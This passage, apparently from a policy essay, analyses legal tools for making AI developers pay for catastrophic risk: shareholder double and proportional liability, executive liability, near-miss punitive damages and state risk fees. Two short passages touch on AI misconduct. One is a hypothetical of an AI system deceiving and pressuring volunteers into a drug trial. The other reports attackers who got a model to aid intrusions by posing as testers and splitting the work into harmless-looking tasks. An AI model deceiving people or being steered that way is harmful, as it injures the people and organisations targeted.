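The law did not explain how to collect the money. Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, describe how receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks, worked out a procedure in court over the next seven decades. A receiver sold the bank's assets and billed the shareholders, sometimes more than once as the losses became clearer, and could charge interest on late payments. Shareholders who also had deposits in the bank could not subtract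 them from the bill, so they had to pay in full and then wait for repayment with the other depositors.

Some insiders who expected trouble nominally sold their shares to an associate with no money but remained the real owners. Others bought shares in their children's names but were still liable. Owning the bank through a holding company did not help either, because the liability passed through to the holding company's shareholders.

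Receivers billed shareholders $181 million and collected $95 million, or 52%. The money collected made up 16% of what depositors and other unsecured creditors received. At a tenth of the failed banks where they billed shareholders, receivers collected less than 18% of the bill, and at another tenth they collected more than 85%.

Double liability lost its political support in the Great Depression, when banks failed and many shareholders who had played no part in running them received bills they could not afford. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance, which made shareholders' money less important to depositors, and let banks issue new shares without double liability. From July 1937, banks could also drop it from their older shares. In *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, Wilson and Kane (1996) argue that double liability ended for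 an economic reason, because it no longer suited large banks with many scattered owners.

### Whether it made banks safer

The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1992 that abolishing double liability was a mistake. Part of their evidence was that bankers often closed a bank while it could still pay all its debts. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed voluntarily. Managers usually owned many of the shares, so they had a strong reason to close before they had to cover losses with their own money. But banks also close for other reasons, such as poor profits, so we can't tell from the number of closures how much double liability contributed.

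*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test, using data on about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression. It compares banks in six states that had ordinary limited liability, such as New Jersey, to banks of similar size in neighbouring states that had double liability, such as New York. The rate of serious trouble was 29% higher under limited liability. Limited-liability banks were 69% more likely to end in a takeover and 20% more likely to close permanently. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the performance of national banks, which had double liability in every state.

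Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank solvent. The difference between the two groups of banks must therefore come from how people behaved beforehand. In 1928 both groups had similar levels of debt and cash, so bankers with limited liability may have made riskier loans, or gambled more after their first losses. Depositors may also have trusted those banks less and withdrawn their money sooner, in which case the difference would be weak evidence that their bankers were less careful.

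Earlier studies had mixed results. In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), Grossman concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. In his data from 1892 to 1930, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. Benjamin Esty found larger fluctuations in asset values at limited-liability banks in three states, while Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found smaller ones at limited-liability banks in New York City.

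Depositors' reactions could explain some of the disagreement. If depositors know that shareholders will share the losses, they may watch the bank less closely and lend it more. *Double Liability at Early American Banks* finds that a change towards greater shareholder liability increased banks' borrowing relative to their capital. However, Aldunate and colleagues list other studies that found the opposite, including Mitchener and Richardson (2013), *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* Such reactions matter less for AI misuse, because people who might die in a pandemic are not lending the developer money and have no loan terms to change.

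Personal liability for managers seems to have had an especially strong effect. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only couples who married after they took effect, so a banker who had married earlier could lose more of his household's wealth. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, made riskier and more fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where a banker's liability had fallen most. Age would not easily explain that pattern, though bankers who married later were presumably younger.

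Managers were usually large shareholders in the 1920s too. In a summary of the Depression study with the same title, Aldunate (2021) suspects that double liability worked mainly by putting more of the managers' own money at risk. If so, it might have less effect at a modern company whose managers own only a small share.

### Doubling what an AI developer's owners can lose

An exact copy of the bank rule would barely affect an AI developer, because modern American companies often set par value at a fraction of a cent. Basing liability on what investors originally paid would help only a little more. Investors had put roughly $250 billion into Anthropic by November 2026, about a sixth of its value at the offer price. To double what shareholders could lose, the law would have to use the shares' market value on a date before the catastrophe, since they might be worth nothing afterwards.

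Suppose the developer's shareholders in the running example stood to lose their $1 trillion and owe another $1 trillion. With $2 trillion at stake, the developer would spend about $700 million more on care, and the risk would halve to 0.05%. Expected harm would fall by $5 billion, but the risk would still be five times the efficient level. The $20 billion delay described earlier would now break even for shareholders, because it would reduce their expected losses by $20 billion.

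If the government could collect only half of the second trillion, roughly the share recovered at national banks, the risk would be 0.067% and the developer would reject the delay. The bank study also suggests a smaller effect than the model does. The distress rate was 29% higher under limited liability, so double liability lowered it by about 22%. The same reduction would lower the developer's risk only to 0.078%. This comparison is loose because many banks failed for reasons that no manager could control.

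Double liability could reduce risk more if combined with a negligence rule. In the running example, a developer meets the efficient standard of care only if it has at least $3.7 trillion at stake. A developer worth $2 trillion would not meet it, leaving a risk of 0.05%. Double liability would raise its stake to $4 trillion, so it would comply and the risk would fall to 0.01%. This works only if the court knows the right standard and shareholders expect to pay at least 84% of the added liability. Receivers collected that large a share in only about a tenth of national bank failures.

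### Why not make shareholders pay everything?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set out the standard defence of limited liability in 1985. If victims could demand the whole shortfall from any shareholder they chose, someone who owned $1,000 of shares in each of 50 companies could lose their house over any one of them. If each company had a 0.1% chance of a ruinous judgment in a year, this investor would face about a 5% chance of losing everything. They would be safer with shares in one or two companies that they could watch closely, but they would lose the benefit of spreading their money. They would also have to watch the other shareholders, since the victims would come to them if nobody else could pay.

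Easterbrook and Fischel also argued that limited liability attracts capital and that stock markets could not work without it. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, replies that stock markets worked before limited liability became universal, and that it attracts extra capital only to the extent that companies leave strangers to pay for the harm the companies cause. That is a good answer where the strangers are accident victims, but LoPucki accepts the arguments about spreading investments and monitoring other owners.

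In 1991, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a way around both problems. Each shareholder would pay a percentage of the shortfall equal to the percentage of the company they owned. Someone who owned 1% would never owe more than 1% of the shortfall, even if the other owners could not pay. The rule would apply only to torts, because a bank can charge a risky company more interest, but a passer-by cannot negotiate with a company before it injures them.

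In the running example the shortfall is $9 trillion, so shareholders would owe $9 for every $1 of shares they held. The owner of 1% would lose $10 billion of shares and owe another $90 billion. Almost nobody has that much, so shareholders' personal wealth would then limit what victims can collect.

Liability is easier to collect from shareholders with smaller stakes. An investment fund with $5 trillion in assets that owned 5% of the developer would owe $450 billion, or 9% of its assets, which would hurt its investors but not ruin them. A retired couple with $10,000 of shares would owe $90,000 and might have to sell their home. Proportional liability therefore raises most of its money from people who have little say in the company, while a founder with a large stake soon has nothing left to collect.

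| Rule for shareholders | Most the owners can lose | Care the developer chooses | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |
| Double liability, half collected | $1.5 trillion | $3.4 billion | 0.067% |
| Double liability, all collected | $2 trillion | $3.7 billion | 0.05% |
| Proportional liability, half collected | $5.5 trillion | $4.7 billion | 0.018% |
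| Proportional liability, all collected | $10 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.01% |

Even collecting half the shortfall would bring the risk much closer to the efficient level. But a government might not want to send out $9 trillion in bills during a pandemic, many of them to ordinary savers. Much smaller bills made double liability unpopular in the 1930s. Shareholders who expected the government not to collect would have less reason to demand caution beforehand.

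### Shares beyond the courts' reach

Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would move to people who could ignore the liability, such as investors in countries that refused to enforce American judgments. These investors would pay slightly more for the shares than Americans would, because they would not expect to pay the liability. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out the same year that jurisdiction is also a problem within the United States, because a state court normally has no power over a shareholder whose only connection with the state is owning part of a company that did harm there. A federal law could reach these shareholders more easily than shareholders abroad.

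At a risk of 0.1%, proportional liability would cost the developer's shareholders an expected $9 billion. If they all sold to investors beyond the courts' reach, this cost would disappear, and so would the extra incentive to take care. But $9 billion is only 0.9% of the company's value. Foreign investors might want a bigger discount than that if buying all the shares meant putting a large part of their wealth into one company, so many of the shares could stay in American hands.

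The law could also impose liability on whoever owned the shares when the developer released the model. That would prevent a rush to sell after a catastrophe, though not a gradual move abroad before it.

LoPucki would exempt ordinary investors and make only the people and companies that control a business liable for its torts, an idea Nina Mendelson proposed for controlling shareholders in 2002. Victims could then usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. To reach controllers abroad, he would require them to accept the authority of American courts to do business in the United States, and would exclude anyone who did not pay. He would also use diplomatic sanctions against countries that sheltered them.

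The threat of exclusion would work well on a foreign technology company that earns billions from American customers. It would have little effect on an investment vehicle whose only assets were shares in the bankrupt developer, or on a foreign developer that gave away an open-weight model and sold nothing in America.

### Moving the danger into another company

Owners can also reduce their potential losses by having another company do the dangerous work. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They argued that large companies stopped doing hazardous work and bought the products from small firms with few assets. The number of small companies can grow for many other reasons, though. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) mentions a contrary study by Richard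 Brooks, who found that oil companies did more of their own work after liability for spills increased, perhaps because they wanted closer control over safety.

A court ruling gives clearer evidence about parent companies. America's Superfund law lets the government charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for a bankrupt subsidiary's site if they had been able to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself helped run the site. Parent companies therefore gained protection where courts had used the broader test, but saw little change where the test was already narrow.

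Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of areas before and after the ruling. Where parents had gained protection, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. The affected plants also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The effects were mainly at subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as the judgment-proof model predicts. The increase was modest, but the subsidiaries were still liable themselves and still had to follow environmental rules.

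A later study linked each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to 39% more toxic emissions (Strategic Management Society, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*). This is weaker evidence of causation, because companies may put their dirtiest plants in separate subsidiaries to begin with.

The same strategy would suit a large technology company with an AI business. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion developed the model in the running example. With all of its value at stake, it would spend $4.4 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.025%. If it moved the model into a subsidiary worth $50 billion and could lose only that subsidiary, it would spend nothing on care and leave a risk of 2%, eighty times as high. In practice, a pandemic would also damage the parent's reputation, which would give it some reason to be careful.

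A company that does little except develop AI has less to gain from putting its main model in a subsidiary, because most of its value would move with the model. But it could separate out a particularly dangerous project. For example, researchers might leave to build a protein-design model with other investors' money, while their old employer kept the right to use the results. The ARCH Act described earlier would hold a parent company liable if it managed a subsidiary's work, but it might not cover an independent spin-off.

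Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, offers a reason to make the original developer liable. He models a principal (here, this would be the developer) that hires another party (the spin-off) to do risky work and cannot see how careful it is. If the hired party may be unable to pay, shifting any part of a fine onto it leads to less care, so the principal should face the entire fine. But Pommey finds that the same rule could produce too much care if the hired party can dictate the terms, as very sought-after researchers might.

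A company can also protect its owners by borrowing. Che and Spier describe New York taxi owners who took out loans against their medallions, the valuable licences that each cab needs. Lenders had first claim on the medallions, so little was left for accident victims. One victim won more than $1 million but collected $10,000. An AI developer could likewise borrow against its data centres and pay the money to its shareholders, who would then have less to lose. Che and Spier propose letting lenders collect before victims up to a fixed limit, with any further loans repaid only after the victims are paid.

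American courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owners. They do so too inconsistently to provide much deterrence. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026, complain that nobody knows when or why it will happen. LoPucki adds that giving a company too little money to pay for its accidents is not enough by itself for courts to pierce the veil. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company's actions* urges courts to create a narrow exception for those who control a company, partly because Canadian legislators are unlikely to act.

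### Liability for the people in charge

The effect of LoPucki's rule would depend on who controls the developer. If one person with $300 billion of other wealth owned the developer with $60 billion, the amount at stake would rise sixfold and the risk would fall from 1.67% to 0.28%. If that person instead owned the developer with $1 trillion, the risk would fall only from 0.1% to 0.077%.

Some developers have no obvious controller with money. Trustees can elect most of Anthropic's board, but if a court decided that they were in control, they would be able to pay almost nothing towards $9 trillion, and few sensible people would agree to replace them as trustees.

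A post on an online forum in September 2026 suggested a much harsher rule. Legislators could label a company that behaved badly enough an "unlimited liability corporation", and its executives could then lose everything they owned. The author did not want such a law yet, but hoped the possibility would worry people who run AI companies. A reader objected that the US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. Congress could avoid that problem with a general law that applied to all frontier developers in advance, which would also let executives know what they stood to lose before they released a model.

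Personal liability can have a large effect on managers even though it adds almost nothing to what victims receive. Suppose the chief executive of the developer with $1 trillion owns 0.1% of the shares, worth $1 billion, and has another $1 billion elsewhere. She bears only a thousandth of what the company spends on care, so if a catastrophe would also take her other $1 billion, she would act as though the company had another $1 trillion at stake. The risk would halve to 0.05%, as it would if shareholders owed a second $1 trillion and paid all of it.

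In general, if a manager owns a fraction s of the company and could personally lose W, she decides as though the company's ability to pay were

y + W/s

A founder with 2% of the shares and $1 billion of other wealth would therefore act as though the company had $50 billion more to lose. An executive with the same other wealth but only 0.01% of the shares would pay less of the cost of care, so the increase would be $10 trillion. That executive would weigh more than the whole harm and be slightly too careful. These figures leave out salaries and reputations, but they suggest why New England's marriage laws had visible effects on banks even though the bankers' household wealth was so small compared with their banks' debts.

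Executives rarely face this liability alone, because companies buy directors' and officers' insurance for them. It pays their legal costs and many of the damages they might owe, and companies often promise to cover the rest. Standard policies exclude claims for physical injury, and a bankrupt developer could not keep its promise, so an executive might still have to pay after a pandemic. But if executives became liable for AI catastrophes, they would ask for insurance that covered them. Legislators who wanted liability to deter executives would have to ban such insurance or make executives pay a large part of the damages themselves.

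Executives could also give their money to relatives or put it in a trust. A simpler approach is to hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if a catastrophe happens. Executives cannot hide money they have not yet received, although they would have to work for the company for some time before much of it built up. Aldunate argues that the bank study supports measures of this kind.

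Prison can deter people regardless of their wealth, and insurance cannot transfer the sentence to someone else. If the chief executive in the example would give up her other $1 billion to avoid prison, certain conviction would halve the risk even if she were not personally liable for damages. If she thought the chance of conviction was only 10%, the risk would fall no lower than 0.091%.

Convictions are difficult because a prosecutor usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an executive knew about a danger or deliberately ignored it. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Don Blankenship had run the company that owned the mine. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a minor offence that carried at most a year in prison, and acquitted him of more serious charges. Prosecutors in that case could rely on detailed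 safety rules, whereas a frontier developer in Illinois writes its own safety framework, and the state's audit law provides only fines for breaking it.

Congress has sometimes made it easier to convict executives. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, was convicted under federal food law because rats had got into a warehouse and he had the authority to prevent it. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975, but his fine was only $250. Judges may be reluctant to send someone to prison for many years without proof that they knew about the danger. But requiring that proof gives executives a reason not to ask for tests that might show a model could help someone make a pathogen.

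## Near-miss damages and state risk fees: charging before the catastrophe

Double liability and pooled payments are meant to raise more money after a catastrophe has bankrupted the developer. Legislators could instead charge the developer earlier, while it can still pay. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of harm, but it can easily pay $10 billion for running a 0.1% risk of that harm.

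*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes using lawsuits over smaller incidents to charge AI developers before a catastrophe happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes that the government charge developers a fee whenever they train a powerful model.

### Damages for a near miss

A near miss is an incident that causes harm the developer can afford to pay for but could easily have become a catastrophe. The victims can normally claim compensatory damages, which cover their own losses. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil would use punitive damages to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

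In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them become ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

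Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters so large that victims could not collect compensation. The court estimates N from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. C_P is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each plaintiff suffered 1% of the compensable harm.

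E_P measures how much preventing injuries like the plaintiff's would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved this kind of injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of E_P across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose a developer expects two lawsuits over $1 million each, and N is $9 billion. One plaintiff is the victim of someone who used the model to make a poison, and the other lost money to an online fraudster. Precautions against poisoners would reduce the risks of poisoning and of a pandemic in the same proportion, so E_P is 1. Precautions against fraud would reduce pandemic risk a fifth as much, so E_P is 0.2. The average E_P is 0.6, and the formula gives the poisoning victim $7.5 billion and the fraud victim $1.5 billion.

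Weil includes this weight because developers might otherwise focus on the incidents that were cheapest to prevent. If both lawsuits carried $4.5 billion, stopping the fraudster would look as valuable as stopping the poisoner. In theory the rest of the formula already discourages this, since preventing half the injuries halves C_T and doubles the punitive damages for the others. But juries would estimate C_T only roughly, so the weight is a useful safeguard.

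Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done. This makes the damages too low unless the developer could have been almost sure of a near miss. If the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To correct this, the court would have to use the $1 million of harm expected beforehand and award $20 billion in total.

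### How much each near miss must carry

In the running example, a catastrophe leaves a shortfall of $9 trillion. Suppose there are k near misses for every catastrophe, and care makes both less likely in the same proportion. If each near miss carries punitive damages of (h − y)/k, the developer minimises

x + p(x)y + kp(x)(h − y)/k = x + p(x)h

The developer now faces the same expected loss as society and spends the efficient $5.3 billion on precautions. If there are ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each must be $900 billion, nearly everything the developer has. If there are a hundred, the damages for each must be $90 billion.

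The table assumes that each near miss also leads to $1 billion in compensatory damages, which the risk figures exclude. The last column caps punitive damages at nine times compensatory damages, for a constitutional reason explained below.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each | Multiple of compensation | Risk that remains | Risk with a limit of nine times compensation |
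|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 trillion | 9,000 | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| 10 | $900 billion | 900 | 0.01% | 0.092% |
| 100 | $90 billion | 90 | 0.01% | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | $9 billion | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the developer can pay only $1 trillion of the $9 trillion, so the plan halves the risk but reduces it no further. Weil accepts this limit. He says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but ten near misses would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. Ten near misses are just enough here because the harm is only ten times what the developer can pay.

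A developer could also profit from preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. At the efficient level of care, it expects to pay $900 million in punitive damages if there are ten near misses per catastrophe. If it prevented nine of every ten, the damages for the remaining one should be $9 trillion, but the developer could pay only $1 trillion. Its expected punitive damages would fall to $100 million. It would therefore spend up to $800 million on preventing near misses, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil acknowledges this problem and says it is why the formula should give heavy weight to E_P. But that weight can't help once the damages exceed what the developer owns.

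### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts would probably strike down most of the awards in the table. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a customer who had caused a fatal crash. It told him his assets were safe, then at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above his policy limit. He and his wife sued, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

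The Supreme Court ruled that the punitive award violated due process, which forbids grossly excessive or arbitrary punishment. It said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The limit may be lower where the compensation is already substantial, and the Court thought an award roughly equal to the compensation was probably right for the Campbells. Weil's clinical trial has a ratio of 200 to 1. The developer with a hundred near misses per catastrophe would need 90 to 1, and a limit of 1 to 1 would leave its risk at about 0.091%.

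The Utah Supreme Court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Weil's plan relies on similar reasoning, since it raises damages in the cases that reach court to make up for harm that never will.

The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) creates another obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. JD Supra explains that a court may consider harm that nearly happened, but only to the plaintiff. Suppose a narrowly averted pandemic would have killed a million of the 340 million people in the United States. The plaintiff's chance of dying would have been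 about one in 340, so at $10 million a life, the potential harm to the plaintiff was about $30,000.

Most states also require proof of malice or recklessness before a court can award punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that courts were unlikely to agree and had not adopted a similar argument by Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. He is more hopeful about legislation. A state could abolish the requirement by statute, which he thinks might also satisfy the Supreme Court's demand that defendants have fair notice of a punishment.

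Notice alone would not solve the problem of the ratio between punitive and compensatory damages. Courts also compare punitive damages with statutory fines for similar conduct, so a large fine would make a large award easier to defend. At present, that comparison would weaken Weil's argument in Illinois, where the biggest fine under the new audit law is $3 million. Legislators could avoid the rule against punishing defendants for harm to people outside the case by making the charge a fine payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

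### Whether misuse gives a warning

In Weil's clinical trial example, a system pursues its task in a way nobody wanted, and by chance it might first do so on a small scale. With misuse, the attacker chooses the target, and someone who wants to kill a million people has no reason to begin with a smaller attack that would alert investigators.

A case Anthropic reported in November 2025 looks more like a warning. Hackers, who Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They told the model they were testing the organisations' defences and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. The model did most of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

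The spying would be a reasonable near miss for an attack on infrastructure, because better account monitoring and detection of false cover stories would help against both spies and someone trying to shut down a power grid. It would be a much weaker near miss for a pandemic. A developer can tighten its safeguards against hacking without changing how the model answers questions about viruses, so E_P would be low for the pandemic risk. Because the spies wanted information, a jury would also have to estimate how likely someone with worse intentions was to exploit the same weakness.

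The victims might never have sued. Organisations that lose secrets to spies often prefer to keep quiet, and they would struggle to put a price on their losses. They would also have to overcome the argument, discussed earlier, that only the attacker should be liable. Anthropic itself revealed the campaign, and if its report could have led to $90 billion in punitive damages, its lawyers might have advised it to say nothing. A legal duty to report incidents would not help much if the penalty for breaking it were a few million dollars.

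Biological attacks may produce even fewer useful cases. If someone fails to make a pathogen, or the police arrest them in time, nobody is injured and there is no plaintiff. Some small attacks have injured people. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, and in 2001 anthrax sent through the post killed five Americans. But neither attack could have grown into a pandemic. An attack with a very contagious virus might go from no injuries to a million deaths, with no stage in between when victims could sue and the developer could afford the damages.

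Weil concedes that his plan works badly for risks unlikely to give such warnings. If developers and their insurers are confident that no near miss will come, they can rationally take too much risk. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but if warnings turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval for new models, as the United States does for drugs. He also told Filan that the plan does not need many near misses, or even any, as long as developers expect them. That is a good answer to the complaint that lawsuits come too late, but it doesn't help if nobody expects a near miss before a pandemic.

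### A government indemnity

Under Trout's plan, developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run, whether or not a near miss had occurred. In return, the government would indemnify them, paying any damages they could not. Trout argues that governments end up helping victims of great disasters, so they may as well charge the companies that create the risk.

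He objects to Weil's plan partly because it sends developers an unclear signal. A developer that might owe enormous damages in an unpredictable lawsuit could decide that lawyers are a better investment than safeguards. A fee, by contrast, is due on a known date, and the developer can find out what would reduce it.

Suppose the developer in the running example still loses its own $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and the government covers the $9 trillion shortfall for a fee of p(x)(h − y). This has the same effect as $9 trillion of insurance with premiums that depend on the developer's level of care. The developer again minimises x + p(x)h and spends the efficient $5.3 billion on care. If it spent only $3.0 billion, the fee would be $9 billion. Spending another $2.3 billion on care would reduce the fee to $900 million.

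Unlike most of the remedies so far, this one works for developers of any size, because the fee makes up for whatever they cannot pay. A start-up worth $6 billion would face costs of about $6.3 billion for care, the fee and its own expected losses, so it could release the model only if investors expected the model to earn more than that.

A flat fee has no effect on care. If the developer owed $9 billion however safe its model was, it would still spend $3.0 billion on care and leave a risk of 0.1%. The fee would stop it from releasing models worth less than $13 billion, the social cost of a release at that level of care. But a developer with proper safeguards could release the same model at a social cost of $6.3 billion, so the flat fee would also prevent some releases worth having.

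| Fee | Amount the developer acts as though it could lose | Care | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a flat fee | $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |
| Based on a tenfold underestimate of the risk | $1.9 trillion | $3.6 billion | 0.053% |
| Based on the average risk of five developers | $2.8 trillion | $4.0 billion | 0.036% |
| Accurate | $10 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.01% |
| Based on a tenfold overestimate | $91 trillion | $7.5 billion | 0.001% |

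If the government underestimates the risk tenfold, its fee removes about half the danger. An overestimate leads to too much care and blocks some worthwhile releases. But with these safeguards, an underestimate costs society about $2.6 billion per release and an overestimate about $1.3 billion, so a government unsure of the risk should lean towards a high fee.

Trout criticises the fees that the American government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity. Each fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. His own plan risks the same mistake, because he recommends setting the fee according to the computing power used in training, and in his sample survey question experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. Like Friedman's formula for dividing the bill, this bases the charge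 on size instead of safety. To reward care, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to know a good deal about each one's safeguards.

### Getting honest estimates from experts

Developers know the most about their models' risks, but they have a reason to understate them. Under Trout's plan, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. It would set respondents' pay using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

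The method is for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts how many of the others will choose each one. An answer earns more if it is surprisingly common:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose experts must say whether a model's risk is above or below 0.1%. The geometric mean of their predictions for the share who will say "above" is 25%, but 40% do. "Above" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. "Below" was less common than predicted, at 60% instead of 75%, and scores −0.22. Respondents also earn something for accurate predictions.

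An expert who has seen worrying evidence has reason to think others have seen it too. She therefore expects "above" to be more common than most respondents predict, so answering honestly also gives her the highest expected score. This reasoning works only if she believes most others will be honest. Trout would ensure that by drawing most respondents from outside the industry.

Developers would still gain from lying if low estimates reduced their fees. A tenfold underestimate would save the developer in the running example about $1.7 billion per release, far more than anyone is likely to earn from a survey. Trout's best solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could then gain only by agreeing to lie for one another, which he would discourage with heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers. But if the survey asked about individual companies, each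 developer would have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks.

Honest experts can still be wrong. The scoring compares their answers only with one another's, not with actual outcomes, so it can't detect when the whole field has underestimated a risk tenfold. Trout says the few tests of the method are encouraging but more are needed.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula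 favours research that many developers find useful, but it also rewards a company for splitting its contribution among friendly donors, so the scheme would need rules against that.

None of this money would be set aside for victims. Even if the government saved every fee, it would need $900 million from each of 10,000 such releases to cover one $9 trillion shortfall. Taxpayers would have to compensate the victims, but this doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer has already paid the fee.

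### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

Researchers at Oxford had earlier proposed a similar charge for biology. In 2012, two research groups reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" experiments would help scientists prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared that they might start one. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits. The study quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

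In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) argued that an independent body could estimate the expected harm from an experiment and add it to the cost of the grant. Scientists on the funding committee would then decide, as they always do, whether the research was worth its price, so nobody would need to put a number on the benefits. For example, a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 trillion pandemic would add $10 million to the price of a $2 million experiment, bringing it to $12 million. The applicants would have a reason to look for a safer method, and the committee might prefer another project.

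The proposal offers two ways to set the price. The government could make laboratories strictly liable and require them to buy insurance, or a public body could assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly. Pielke later supported the insurance option in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*. The money from direct charges might go to the agencies that would deal with a pandemic, though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether countries should share it. The proposal would also increase research budgets to match the charges, so that biology as a whole did not lose money.

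Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, consider insurance better suited to accidents and a public charge better suited to misuse. If a terrorist used information from a published paper, the victims might spend years trying to prove that the laboratory was liable, whereas a charge paid beforehand requires no such proof. Responsibility can be hard to establish even for accidents. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped through poorly maintained drains at a research site in Pirbright, England, in 2007, farmers and the government bore much of the cost because nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent.

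They also warn against making laboratories pay more after they report an accident or a near miss, since that would discourage reporting. They would leave recent accidents out of the risk assessment or forbid insurers to raise premiums because of them. Weil's plan, by contrast, makes the developer pay when a near miss occurs. Their worry is especially relevant to AI misuse, because a developer may be the only one who knows that its model helped an attacker.

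When the American government lifted the funding pause in December 2017, it introduced a case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals rather than a price.

### Estimates, lobbying and legal authority

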